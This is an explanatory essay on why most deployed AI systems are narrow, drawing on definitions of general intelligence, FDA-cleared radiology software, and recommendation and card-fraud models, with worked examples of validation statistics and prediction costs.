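# Narrow and general AI: why most deployed systems are narrow and which of their components carry over to general intelligence

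## What narrow and general mean, and the claim about shared components

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or a small family of tasks, and people have to rebuild or retrain it before it can do others. Chess programs and spam filters are narrow. A general system can take on many kinds of problems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, although researchers' definitions conflict. The general-purpose models behind today's chat assistants fall between narrow systems and AGI. One such model can do many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt, even if people still do some of them better.

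For most of the history of AI, the systems that worked were narrow, and general systems were only hoped for. How much of the AI in use is still narrow, and why? Does the engineering inside narrow systems help anyone build a general one? The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a claim on both points in 2014, in a short passage definite enough to check against cases.

### Bostrom's claim

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) surveyed the AI of its day, including hearing aids that filter out background noise, route-finders, book recommenders, face recognition at border crossings, and software that monitors card payments for fraud. Bostrom wrote that the line between AI and ordinary software is blurry, and that it is more useful to distinguish systems with a narrow range of cognitive capability from those whose problem-solving capacities apply more generally. He added that essentially all the systems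 then in use were narrow, but that many contained components that "might also play a role" in a future AGI "or be of service in its development" (p. 19 of the paperback).

Bostrom named five kinds of component, and the same chapter supplies an example of each.

- A classifier assigns an input to one of several categories, or scores how well the input fits one. A Bayesian spam filter, for instance, estimates how likely an email is to be junk.
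- A search algorithm explores possible moves, steps or solutions and keeps the best. The program that solved checkers looked ahead through lines of play and drew on a database of 39 trillion endgame positions.
- A planner finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The US military used one called DART to plan and schedule its logistics in Operation Desert Storm in 1991.
- A solver finds or checks answers to problems stated in exact logical or mathematical form. Chip manufacturers run automated theorem provers on a circuit design before they produce it.
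- A representational framework is a scheme for encoding knowledge so that a program can use it. The expert systems of the 1980s drew conclusions from facts that programmers had collected from human specialists and written out by hand in a formal language.

The kinds overlap, since a planner usually searches through possible sequences of actions and a solver often searches too. But the list is not entirely arbitrary, because three of its items address a difficulty that Bostrom describes a few pages earlier. Suppose a program has to find a proof in a system with five axioms and one rule of inference, and simply tries every combination. A five-line proof means checking 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. A fifty-line proof means checking 5⁵⁰, about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which no computer could get through. Early AI programs ran into this "combinatorial explosion" whenever their problems grew, and the remedies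 Bostrom lists are heuristic search (search guided by rules of thumb), planning and flexible abstract representations. A general system would meet the same explosion in every field it worked in, so it would probably need some version of the same remedies, though it might not take them from existing narrow systems.

### A yardstick for carry-over

Bostrom's claim about components is hard to refute because he hedged it with "many" and "might" and joined two very different roles with an "or". Saying that a spam filter might become part of a general system is a strong claim, but saying that it might help develop one is weak, since compilers and spreadsheets help too. A useful check would establish which role, if either, a given component has come to play.

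Components also differ in their role, because the general-purpose assistants of the 2020s consist of a trained model and a good deal of ordinary software around it. A component can be part of the trained model. It can have helped developers make the model without becoming part of it. It can be an outside tool, a separate program that the model calls while working on a request. Or it can have stayed in its narrow field and contributed nothing to these assistants.

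The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) defended the pessimistic answer before Bostrom's book appeared. He recalled that people in the 1960s expected programs like the later Deep Blue (IBM's chess computer), Mathematica (a mathematics package) and Google to be big steps towards machines that can really think. He judged that they were not stepping stones, though they had yielded useful tools and insights. His view is closer to Bostrom's than it sounds, because "useful tools" is compatible with two of the four outcomes, service in development and tools that a general system calls. They differ over whether anything from the narrow programs ends up inside the general system.

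To apply the yardstick one has to know what the inside of such a model is, and how developers produce it. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text. The network receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every word or word-fragment that could follow; a training program then compares this forecast with what the passage really contains and computes a penalty,

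L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the piece of text at position t and p is the probability the network gave it. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the right word a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7 at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, then repeats the step over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the account of a benchmark that tests how systems cope with unfamiliar problems, the transformer (the network design of 2017 on which today's main language models rest) made it possible to keep raising performance with more data and computing power and no further change of design. That approach dominated AGI research from 2019 to 2024.

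A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model writes several answers to the same request, a scoring method rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a second network trained on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. This kind of reinforcement learning also produced "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

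When training ends, the finished model contains the network design and the weights. Anything used only to select the training text or score the answers is part of making the model, not part of the model itself. A calculator or chess engine that the assistant calls during a conversation is an outside tool. Some abilities will remain hard to classify, because a network may learn in training to do something that used to need a separate program, such as sorting messages into categories, without an engineer building that program in. Such an ability shows that the general model can do the narrow system's job, but it is weaker evidence for Bostrom's claim than a method that engineers took from a narrow system and built in.

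### Where the words came from

"Narrow" and "general" have displaced an older pair of terms, "weak" and "strong", and people still confuse the two pairs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "weak" or "cautious" AI for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong" AI for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. This distinction doesn't depend on how many kinds of task a computer can do. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program was very narrow, but proponents of strong AI claimed that it understood the story. Searle denied this, on grounds that would apply equally to a machine able to do every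 task a person can.

The meaning of "strong AI" then changed. Bostrom quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who used "weak AI" for building aids to human thought and "strong AI" for mechanising human-level intelligence. Bostrom treats "strong AI" in this sense as another name for AGI. Readers therefore have to check whether an author is using the term in Searle's sense, which concerns understanding, or in Nilsson's, which concerns the level of ability.

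The term "narrow AI" seems to come from the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, but the evidence is thin. Goertzel thought it came from one of Kurzweil's books but was not certain. As examples of narrow AI, Goertzel gave Deep Blue and the Stanford car that won a US government race for driverless vehicles, both of which "just do one particular thing".

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trace the expression "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do the work of a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. The phrase did not catch on then. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, it came up again around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and wanted a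 less provocative name. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term. In the preface of the finished volume, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) applied it to research that aimed to engineer general intelligence directly and in the short term.

None of these people meant that a general system could solve any problem. Goertzel placed AGI between narrow programs and the "totally general" intelligence of mathematical theory, which would need more computing power than the physical universe contains. But the founders did not fully agree on what "general" meant, and the disagreement has lasted. Legg's definition, as Morris and colleagues report it, was based on performance: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Goertzel stressed learning. His machine would enter a new setting and work out for itself how to reach its goals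 there, as a person does who moves to a foreign country and picks up the language.

### Three definitions of generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on two scales, performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system does better than all of them. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. A Competent AGI would have to reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and could do far better on some. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or what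 share of them a system must pass.

A group of 33 authors tried to fill such a gap with psychology. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard: an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad as that person's and at least as strong. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It yields ten abilities:

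- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability contributes at most 10 percentage points to the total, and a total of 100% means AGI. Equal weights favour breadth, since a system that excels at mathematics cannot make up for being unable to remember. Abilities that tend to occur together in people may not be the right units for a machine, but the scheme at least sets out in advance what to test.

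*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into new skills, rather than as a sum of skills. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on record and returns the action stored there. Given enough recorded situations, the table could master any video game without learning anything that helps with the next one.

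For Chollet, a system is general to the extent that it can handle situations that neither it nor its developers have met. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by listing every position encounters nothing new, so it does not generalise at all. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly. Chollet reserves the highest level for the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, which only living creatures had in 2019. Generality is therefore a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, adopted a definition of AGI that ties this range to people: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

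Boris Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published monograph, also looks at adaptation but asks who carries it out. A system is narrow in a given setting if, whenever the setting changes in a way that matters, a person has to change the system from outside. Kriuk turns this into an index,

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ,

where h is the number of settings that people must choose to make the system work on a new task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of that specialist's. A system that needs 5 such choices where the specialist needs 50, and performs 95% as well, has an index of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

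### A chess engine and a chat assistant

The definitions are not interchangeable, because they lead to more or less the same classification for a chess engine but different ones for a chat assistant.

| What the definition measures | Chess engine | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth at a given level of performance | Superhuman, but narrow | General, at the lowest level in 2023 |
| Cognitive profile of an educated adult | Close to 0% | Part of the way: 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
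| Efficiency in learning new tasks | Practically none | Some, and growing |
| Who does the adapting | Narrow | Mostly narrow |

Morris and colleagues put Stockfish, a leading chess engine, in their top performance class and in the narrow column. On the ten-ability test it would score close to zero, since it cannot read a question and chess is not one of the abilities. For Chollet, the engine's strength is evidence of its builders' intelligence. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and we rightly take their play as a sign of a wider ability to learn. We can't infer this about a program, because engineers used their own general intelligence to produce it.

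Whether a chat assistant counts as narrow or general depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues called the assistants of September 2023 "Emerging AGI", and in the same table listed the best language models as competent narrow AI for a few tasks such as short essays and simple code. Those ratings are three years old and today's models are much stronger, but without an agreed set of tasks nobody can readily determine their current level. On the psychological test, the assistant scores high for knowledge and zero for storing long-term memories, so by that measure its abilities are broad but incomplete.

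Assessments of AI under the learning definition have changed as the technology has. In 2019 Chollet regarded the neural networks of the time as local generalisers, not very different from lookup tables. By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation credited reasoning models with a real but limited ability to adapt, strongest in fields that their training covers well and where a program can check answers exactly. The foundation's newest test gives a system unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need.

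Kriuk judges the assistant most harshly, calling it mostly narrow however many subjects it covers, because people do the adapting when they write its prompts, choose the documents it may consult and retrain it when the world changes. The point about retraining is fair, but needing prompts doesn't make a system narrow. A new employee also has to be told what the job is, and no one calls the employee narrow for that.

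*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar comparison using one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance alone. It failed under the levels defined by Morris and colleagues, the definition based on ten abilities, and Chollet's definition based on learning efficiency. Because one author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure it. The paper still argues persuasively that the definitions measure different things and that better test results will not make them converge.

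Bostrom's statement that essentially all systems in use are narrow is ambiguous in the same way. In 2014 this hardly mattered, because a spam filter or a route-finder is narrow on every definition. Applied to a chat assistant, the statement is false if generality means breadth, and still arguable if it means learning a new task as readily as a person does. In the everyday sense, a system is narrow if people must rebuild or retrain it before it can do a different kind of task. A chat assistant isn't narrow in that sense either, because it can translate a letter and then debug a program without being retrained.

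## Medical imaging software: approved one task at a time

Bostrom's statement that nearly all systems in use are narrow is easiest to check in fields that keep a register of them, such as medicine. A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes summaries of what the products are for and how their makers tested them. These summaries also give some idea of why the products are narrow.

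### The FDA's list

The FDA keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. The update of 4 September 2026 had 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The agency authorised 42 of these devices in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA warns that its staff find the devices mainly by searching the published summaries for AI-related terms.

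Radiology accounted for 1,164 of the 1,524 devices (76%) at the end of March 2026, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found that radiology's share of new authorisations peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. The paper links radiology's dominance to several advantages: hospitals digitised their images early, developers had large labelled collections to train on, and scanner makers could add AI to machines they already sold. Classifying an image is also an unusually well-defined task.

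Few of these products seem to rest on a foundation model, which is a network, such as a language model, that developers train broadly on a large body of data and then adapt to particular uses. There is no official count, although the FDA said in 2025 that it would explore ways of tagging such devices. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and, according to IntuitionLabs, found no evidence of a language model in any of them. Foundation models for medical images have arrived since, and public records show at least four cleared devices that use one, three from the Israeli company Aidoc and one from DeepHealth.

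### A brain-bleed detector, from training to label

Scaida BrainCT-ICH, made by the Canadian company mlHealth 360, is a typical product. The FDA (2025) cleared it for sale in November. It analyzes CT scans of the head (X-ray images that show the brain in slices) and alerts a radiologist to possible bleeding inside the skull, so that the radiologist can look at that scan sooner.

The narrowing starts with the training data. mlHealth 360 describes its training data only as a database of images, but the Australian company Harrison-AI gives more detail about Annalise Enterprise, which looks for strokes on the same kind of scan. The file from the FDA (2026) describes more than 200,000 brain scans that trained radiologists labelled for the findings of interest. A network trained this way learns to reproduce the labels. If nobody labelled tumours, the network has no output for tumours, however many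 appeared in the training scans.

mlHealth 360 then validated its finished program on 294 stored scans from three American institutions, two of which had played no part in development. Three neuroradiologists determined that 188 of the scans (63.9%) showed a bleed. The program flagged 163 of those 188, a sensitivity of 86.7%, and correctly left alone 94 of the 106 scans without a bleed, a specificity of 88.7%.

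The company had decided in advance that, for both measures, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) had to be above 80%. The program passed narrowly, with lower ends of 81.1% and 81.2%.

Such a test measures how well the program finds bleeds, not how well it would find anything else. Even for bleeds, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how many of the scans show one. In the test, 163 of the 175 alerts (93%) were correct because most of the scans showed a bleed. In a hospital where one head scan in ten shows a bleed, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only 46% of the alerts correct.

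A statement of intended use fixes what the company may sell the program for. Scaida's covers CT scans taken without contrast dye, in patients aged 22 or over, for suspected bleeding only. The test scans included five types of bleed, but the program does not tell the radiologist which type it suspects. It is not for diagnosis, and the radiologist still has to read the full images. Harrison-AI's statement for stroke is even more detailed. It requires the area of dead tissue to have a core of at least 5 millilitres and excludes strokes in the brainstem. The FDA file for the company's bleed detector, named Annalise Enterprise, has its own list of findings.

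The legal process also favours familiar tasks. The FDA "cleared" Scaida rather than "approving" it. To get clearance under the 510(k) procedure, a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, with the same intended use. Lee and Youn found that 96.2% of the AI devices authorised up to the end of 2025 took this route. mlHealth 360 compared its program with an earlier bleed detector, InferRead CT Stroke.AI, and did not have to run a clinical trial. A company with no such predecessor has to use a slower procedure for novel devices, or a much more demanding one if the risk is high.

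### What it would take to validate fifty findings

The arithmetic of validation also favours narrow products. Suppose a developer expects a sensitivity of s and needs the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed s₀. Under the Wilson method, a standard way of calculating such intervals that reproduces mlHealth 360's figures, the required number of positive cases is

n ≥ 1.96² × s₀(1 − s₀) / (s − s₀)²,

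where 1.96 is the constant that goes with 95% confidence. For s = 0.867 and s₀ = 0.80 this gives about 137 scans that really show a bleed. But a developer who stopped at 137 would be gambling, since the measured sensitivity will come out below the true one about half the time. An 80% chance of passing takes about 255 positive scans.

Now suppose the program reports fifty findings, all with that same true sensitivity, and the developer wants every one to pass. With 255 positive scans for each finding, the chance that all fifty pass is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, if the results are independent. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer needs a chance of about 99.6% on each finding. That takes some 620 positive scans per finding, or 31,000 altogether, about 120 times the 255 needed for a single finding. If a finding appears in only one of every thousand scans, collecting 620 examples means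 searching about 620,000 scans.

A developer could avoid most of this work by reporting one average over all the findings, but the average might hide a dangerous failure on one of them. A program that catches 97% of cases for each of 49 findings and none for the fiftieth still averages 95%.

The burden shrinks as programs improve. At a true sensitivity of 97%, roughly 30 positive scans give a single finding an 80% chance of passing. A developer may also drop the findings that fail and seek clearance for the rest. So validation does not rule out broad products, but each additional finding adds work, most of all where the program is mediocre or the condition is rare.

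### Eleven findings in one product

Aidoc's program CARE Multi-triage CT Body covers more findings than most. In January 2026 the FDA cleared it to flag eleven findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, including appendicitis, blocked bowels, pelvic fractures, and injuries to the spleen, liver and kidneys (FDA, 2026).

Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 scans, of which between 139 and 154 were positive. The eleven tests had 1,584 positive results in total. The company needed only 1,769 different scans because it could use the same scan to test several findings. Sensitivity ranged from 94% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and every lower bound was well above 80%. These results show that a program can cover eleven findings and still be accurate on each. The figures are better than Scaida's, but the organs and cases differ, so they do not show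 that Aidoc's method is better.

Aidoc made the program by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training it further on labelled images of each condition. It then locked the algorithm so that the program does not keep learning in use. To show equivalence, Aidoc compared the program with an earlier product of its own that flags only one condition, a tear in the wall of the aorta. Aidoc had also built that product from a foundation model. A broadly trained model can therefore be used in a product that flags one finding or eleven, depending on the further training and testing.

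Aidoc's larger product covers more tasks, but it is still narrow in the sense that people have to retrain it for others. *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company's platform covers 14 findings, counting three earlier clearances. To cover air around the lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysms and shoulder injuries, Aidoc made another submission to the FDA. A chat assistant can at least attempt a new task when a doctor asks, but this program cannot take on a fifteenth condition that way.

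DeepHealth's chest X-ray program is similar. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the company trained its foundation model on large volumes of chest X-rays, and customers in Europe already use the same model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year. The American clearance covers four categories of finding, such as nodules and abnormalities in the space around the lung. DeepHealth expects the model to speed up the development of other models. This foundation model is broad only compared with a single-finding detector, and it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing letters or debugging programs.

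Aidoc and DeepHealth have used broad pre-training, the approach that made general-purpose models possible, to build narrow products faster. Bostrom expected borrowing in the other direction, with parts of narrow systems turning up in general ones.

### General-purpose models and radiologists on the same cases

If general-purpose models read scans badly, that alone would explain why hospitals buy specialist software, even without regulation. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (September 2025) tested this with 50 difficult "spot diagnoses" from several kinds of scan, in which the reader has to name the condition from the images. Board-certified radiologists, radiology trainees and five leading AI models took the test. The researchers used the models through their ordinary web pages with the reasoning modes switched on.

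| Reader | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |

With 50 cases, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, but the gap between the models and the specialists is much too wide to be due to chance. The test used expert-level cases, and even trainees got fewer than half of them right, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on routine scans. OpenAI and Google have since released considerably stronger models, so the table reflects what was available in autumn 2025.

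Another experiment from that autumn shows how much the score depends on the task. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude received clinical notes along with the image in 50 cases. ChatGPT was right in 42 (84%) and Claude in 38 (76%). The difference between 84% and RadLE's 30% does not show that the models had improved, because the cases were different and the notes gave the models information that the images alone did not.

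Neither set of scores includes cleared software such as Scaida. Comparing general-purpose models with that software matters more to a hospital than comparing them with radiologists, because the software only has to flag suspicious scans for a radiologist to read, which is much easier than naming a rare disease. A general-purpose model could fail RadLE and still detect bleeds well.

### Why the products are narrow

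The poor performance of general models is enough to explain why the older devices are narrow. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA had authorised 637 of the 1,614 devices by the end of 2022, before public chat assistants could accept images, so their makers had no general-purpose model to choose. RadLE suggests that even in 2025 a hospital would have been unwise to rely on a general model for hard cases.

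This explanation is weaker for the newest products. Aidoc's scores do not suggest that accuracy suffers when one product covers more conditions. For each extra finding, the company had to supply labelled scans for training and for testing, and add a line to the statement of intended use. The training scans were an engineering need, since the foundation model evidently required the further training. The test scans and the added line follow from the way the FDA evaluates devices.

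Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why regulators find it so hard to extend task-by-task approval to general-purpose models. When a system has one task, evaluators know what to measure, can sample the inputs it will receive, and can repeat one another's tests. A general-purpose model has no single task to test and no fixed set of uses, so evaluators fall back on tests of broad capabilities such as reasoning, which are often a poor guide to performance on a particular job.

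In an executive summary, the FDA acknowledged open questions about how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August the FDA (2026) asked the public in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. A company with a bleed detector can look up how an earlier one was cleared, but a company seeking clearance for an assistant to "read scans" would not know what evidence to submit.

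Liability is probably another reason manufacturers keep their software narrow. The intended-use statements leave the radiologist responsible for reading the scan, and a manufacturer that promises only to flag bleeds is responsible for only one kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that general-purpose models reach users through a chain of separate firms, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. We can only guess how much this influences manufacturers.

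The standard of evidence for a narrow device is quite low. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. A bleed detector can reach the market with evidence from 294 stored scans. The rules keep products narrow mainly because they are easy to satisfy for one finding and undefined for an open-ended system, and less because they are strict.

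The incentives are also beginning to change. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices in one industry count for 2025 came with an advance agreement that lets the maker carry out certain planned updates without a new submission. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, agreed to pay hospitals extra for eligible inpatient use of Aidoc's eleven-finding product from October 2026. The extra payment rewards software that covers several findings, though only findings on a fixed list.

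On balance, the weakness of general models explains most of the current list, and testing and regulation explain a growing share of new additions. A trial comparing current general-purpose models with cleared software on the same routine scans would best settle how large that share is. The FDA may have to work out how to test software with open-ended output before then. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that Aidoc has developed First Read, a program that examines chest X-rays and drafts the text of the radiologist's report. The designation gives the program priority in the FDA's review but is not permission to sell it. A report can mention anything visible in the image, so a test that counts hits and misses for a fixed list of findings would cover only part of what First Read might write.

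## Recommendation and fraud detection: cheap predictions in very large numbers

The software that ranks films for a streaming service and the software that screens card payments are both as narrow as a bleed detector, even though a streaming service needs no agency's clearance to recommend a film. The main reason is that these systems make enormous numbers of predictions, most of them worth very little and needed within a fraction of a second, so a small model built for one job has a large advantage over a general one.

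### How a recommender picks from millions of items

A recommender represents every user and every item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To estimate how well an item suits a user, the program multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products:

score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ,

where u is the user's list and v the item's. Suppose the lists have only two numbers and a user has (0.9, 0.1). A thriller with (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a cartoon with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the program prefers the thriller. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them to raise the scores of items that users really watched or bought and lower the scores of others. Real lists are much longer, and most of their numbers have no meaning that a person could name.

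This comparison takes so little computation that it can serve as a first stage. The company computes the items' lists in advance and stores them in an index, which finds the closest matches without checking every item. This step narrows millions of items to perhaps a few hundred. A slower, more accurate model then ranks those, using details such as the time of day, the device and what the user watched last. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this "retrieve-and-rank" strategy as the one most modern recommenders use.

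The second stage takes a great deal of human work. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix's established ranking model relies on thousands of features designed by engineers, and that adding a new type of content often requires new features, a new network design and new infrastructure. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025), a paper from LinkedIn, reports that ranking and recommendation systems often incorporate thousands of predictive models. If we count systems rather than users, a single large platform like this adds thousands of narrow systems to the total.

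### How decision trees score a card payment

A fraud model turns each payment into one number, the probability of fraud. Many companies use decision trees for this. A tree is a branching series of yes/no questions, such as whether the amount is more than five times the cardholder's usual spending and whether the shop is abroad. The answers lead to an endpoint that holds a small positive or negative number. In gradient boosting, the training program builds hundreds of trees one after another and fits each to the errors that the earlier trees left. XGBoost is a widely used program for this method. To score a payment, it adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability:

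p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + t₁ + … + tₘ)),

where tᵢ is the number from tree i and b is a starting value that reflects how common fraud is. Fraud makes up about one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's fraud system. That rate gives a b of about −6.9. If the trees add 6.0 for a suspicious payment, its probability of fraud comes to about 29%.

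*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes an XGBoost model at a European retail bank. It uses 87 features of the payment, the location, the device and the cardholder's recent spending. The bank allows 200 milliseconds for the whole process. The model catches 83% of frauds, and 71% of its alerts are correct. The bank blocks a suspicious payment or sends it to a human analyst, depending on the amount and the model's confidence.

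Much of the accuracy comes from features that people designed. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) measured this with average precision, a score of up to 1 that is higher when a model ranks frauds near the top of its list. On Sparkov, a synthetic set of card payments, XGBoost scored 0.930. Without any of the features derived from the payment amount, such as its ratio to the cardholder's average, it scored 0.336. Using XGBoost to detect insurance fraud would require designing new features and training it again. Synthetic data also make the method look more accurate than it is on real payments: on IEEE-CIS, a set of real online payments, it scored 0.548.

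Some companies have stopped using tree-based models. Stripe assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds. In mid-2022, its engineers replaced a combination of XGBoost and a neural network with a neural network alone, which cut training time by over 85%. Removing XGBoost without other changes would have lowered the share of frauds caught by 1.5%, so the engineers first had to redesign the network. According to the research firm WhiteSight, Stripe has since built a single foundation model for payments to replace several hand-built ones.

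### What 100 million predictions cost

The following example is an illustration. Suppose a payment company scores 100 million payments a day and has 100 milliseconds for each.

The small model is Wu's XGBoost classifier, which has 500 trees of at most seven questions each. On a laptop with no graphics processor, it took up to 4.5 microseconds per payment. At that speed, a day's 100 million payments take 450 seconds of computing, which would cost about 13 cents, assuming a comparable server costs $1 an hour.

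Claude Haiku 5.5 is an example of a small, inexpensive general-purpose model. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends it for high-volume classification and lists prices from $0.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $0.50 per million of output. At those prices, each prediction costs $0.00015 if a payment takes 1,000 tokens to describe and the model writes 100 tokens in reply, including its reasoning.

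| | Dedicated tree model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 million predictions | $0.13 | $15,000 |
| Time per prediction | 0.0045 milliseconds | roughly 370 milliseconds |
| Within the 100-millisecond limit? | Yes | No |

The 13-cent estimate is unrealistically low, because a real company needs spare machines and software to compute the features. But even with ten servers running around the clock, at $240 a day, the small model costs about a sixtieth as much.

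The estimate of 370 milliseconds is rough. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) reports that users cannot turn off the model's reasoning, and that a simple drawing at the low-effort setting took 7 seconds and cost 0.0936 cents. At the published price, that cost corresponds to about 1,870 tokens, or about 270 tokens a second. At that speed, a 100-token reply would take about 370 milliseconds, nearly four times the limit.

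For fraud detection, time is a more serious obstacle than money. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the $15,000 comes to 15 cents per fraudulent payment, and a bank would pay that for a model that caught noticeably more fraud. The bank could also send only doubtful payments to the general model and use the tree model for the rest. Money matters more for recommendations. If 100 million visits a day each require scores for 500 items, with a separate request for each score, the bill is $7.5 million a day. Scoring many items in one request would reduce it sharply.

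Prices are also falling quickly. Willison notes that the previous Haiku, released almost a year earlier, cost ten times as much per token, although the new one splits the same text into about 25% more tokens. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to use narrow systems than it was a year ago.

### Trees, pretrained tabular models and language models

Besides being slower and more expensive, general-purpose models are usually worse than conventional methods at making predictions from tables of numbers. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 small tables as text and asked it to fill in the missing labels without using tools. Over 11 datasets, it scored about 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common label and 1 means matching the best of eight conventional methods.

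The number of columns caused the difficulty. Claude could find and copy an answer placed among 60 columns, so it could evidently read the table. But when the researchers re-expressed the same data in more columns, Claude's accuracy fell, while that of the conventional methods held steady or improved. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better than guessing on most datasets, and the bank's fraud model uses 87 features. The ban on tools makes this a test of the language model alone. An assistant that can run code could train an XGBoost model on the table and use it to make the predictions.

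Some studies report better results for language models, but not all of them hold up. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, discusses Tabula-8B, a language model adapted to tables. Its developers reported a lead of 5 to 15 percentage points over XGBoost, but other researchers later found that some of its test data had leaked into its training data. *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) provides a sounder result. It introduced InsightTab, which uses a language model to draw general rules from the training rows. Given all the training data, InsightTab beat XGBoost on three of nine datasets, and XGBoost was best on the other six.

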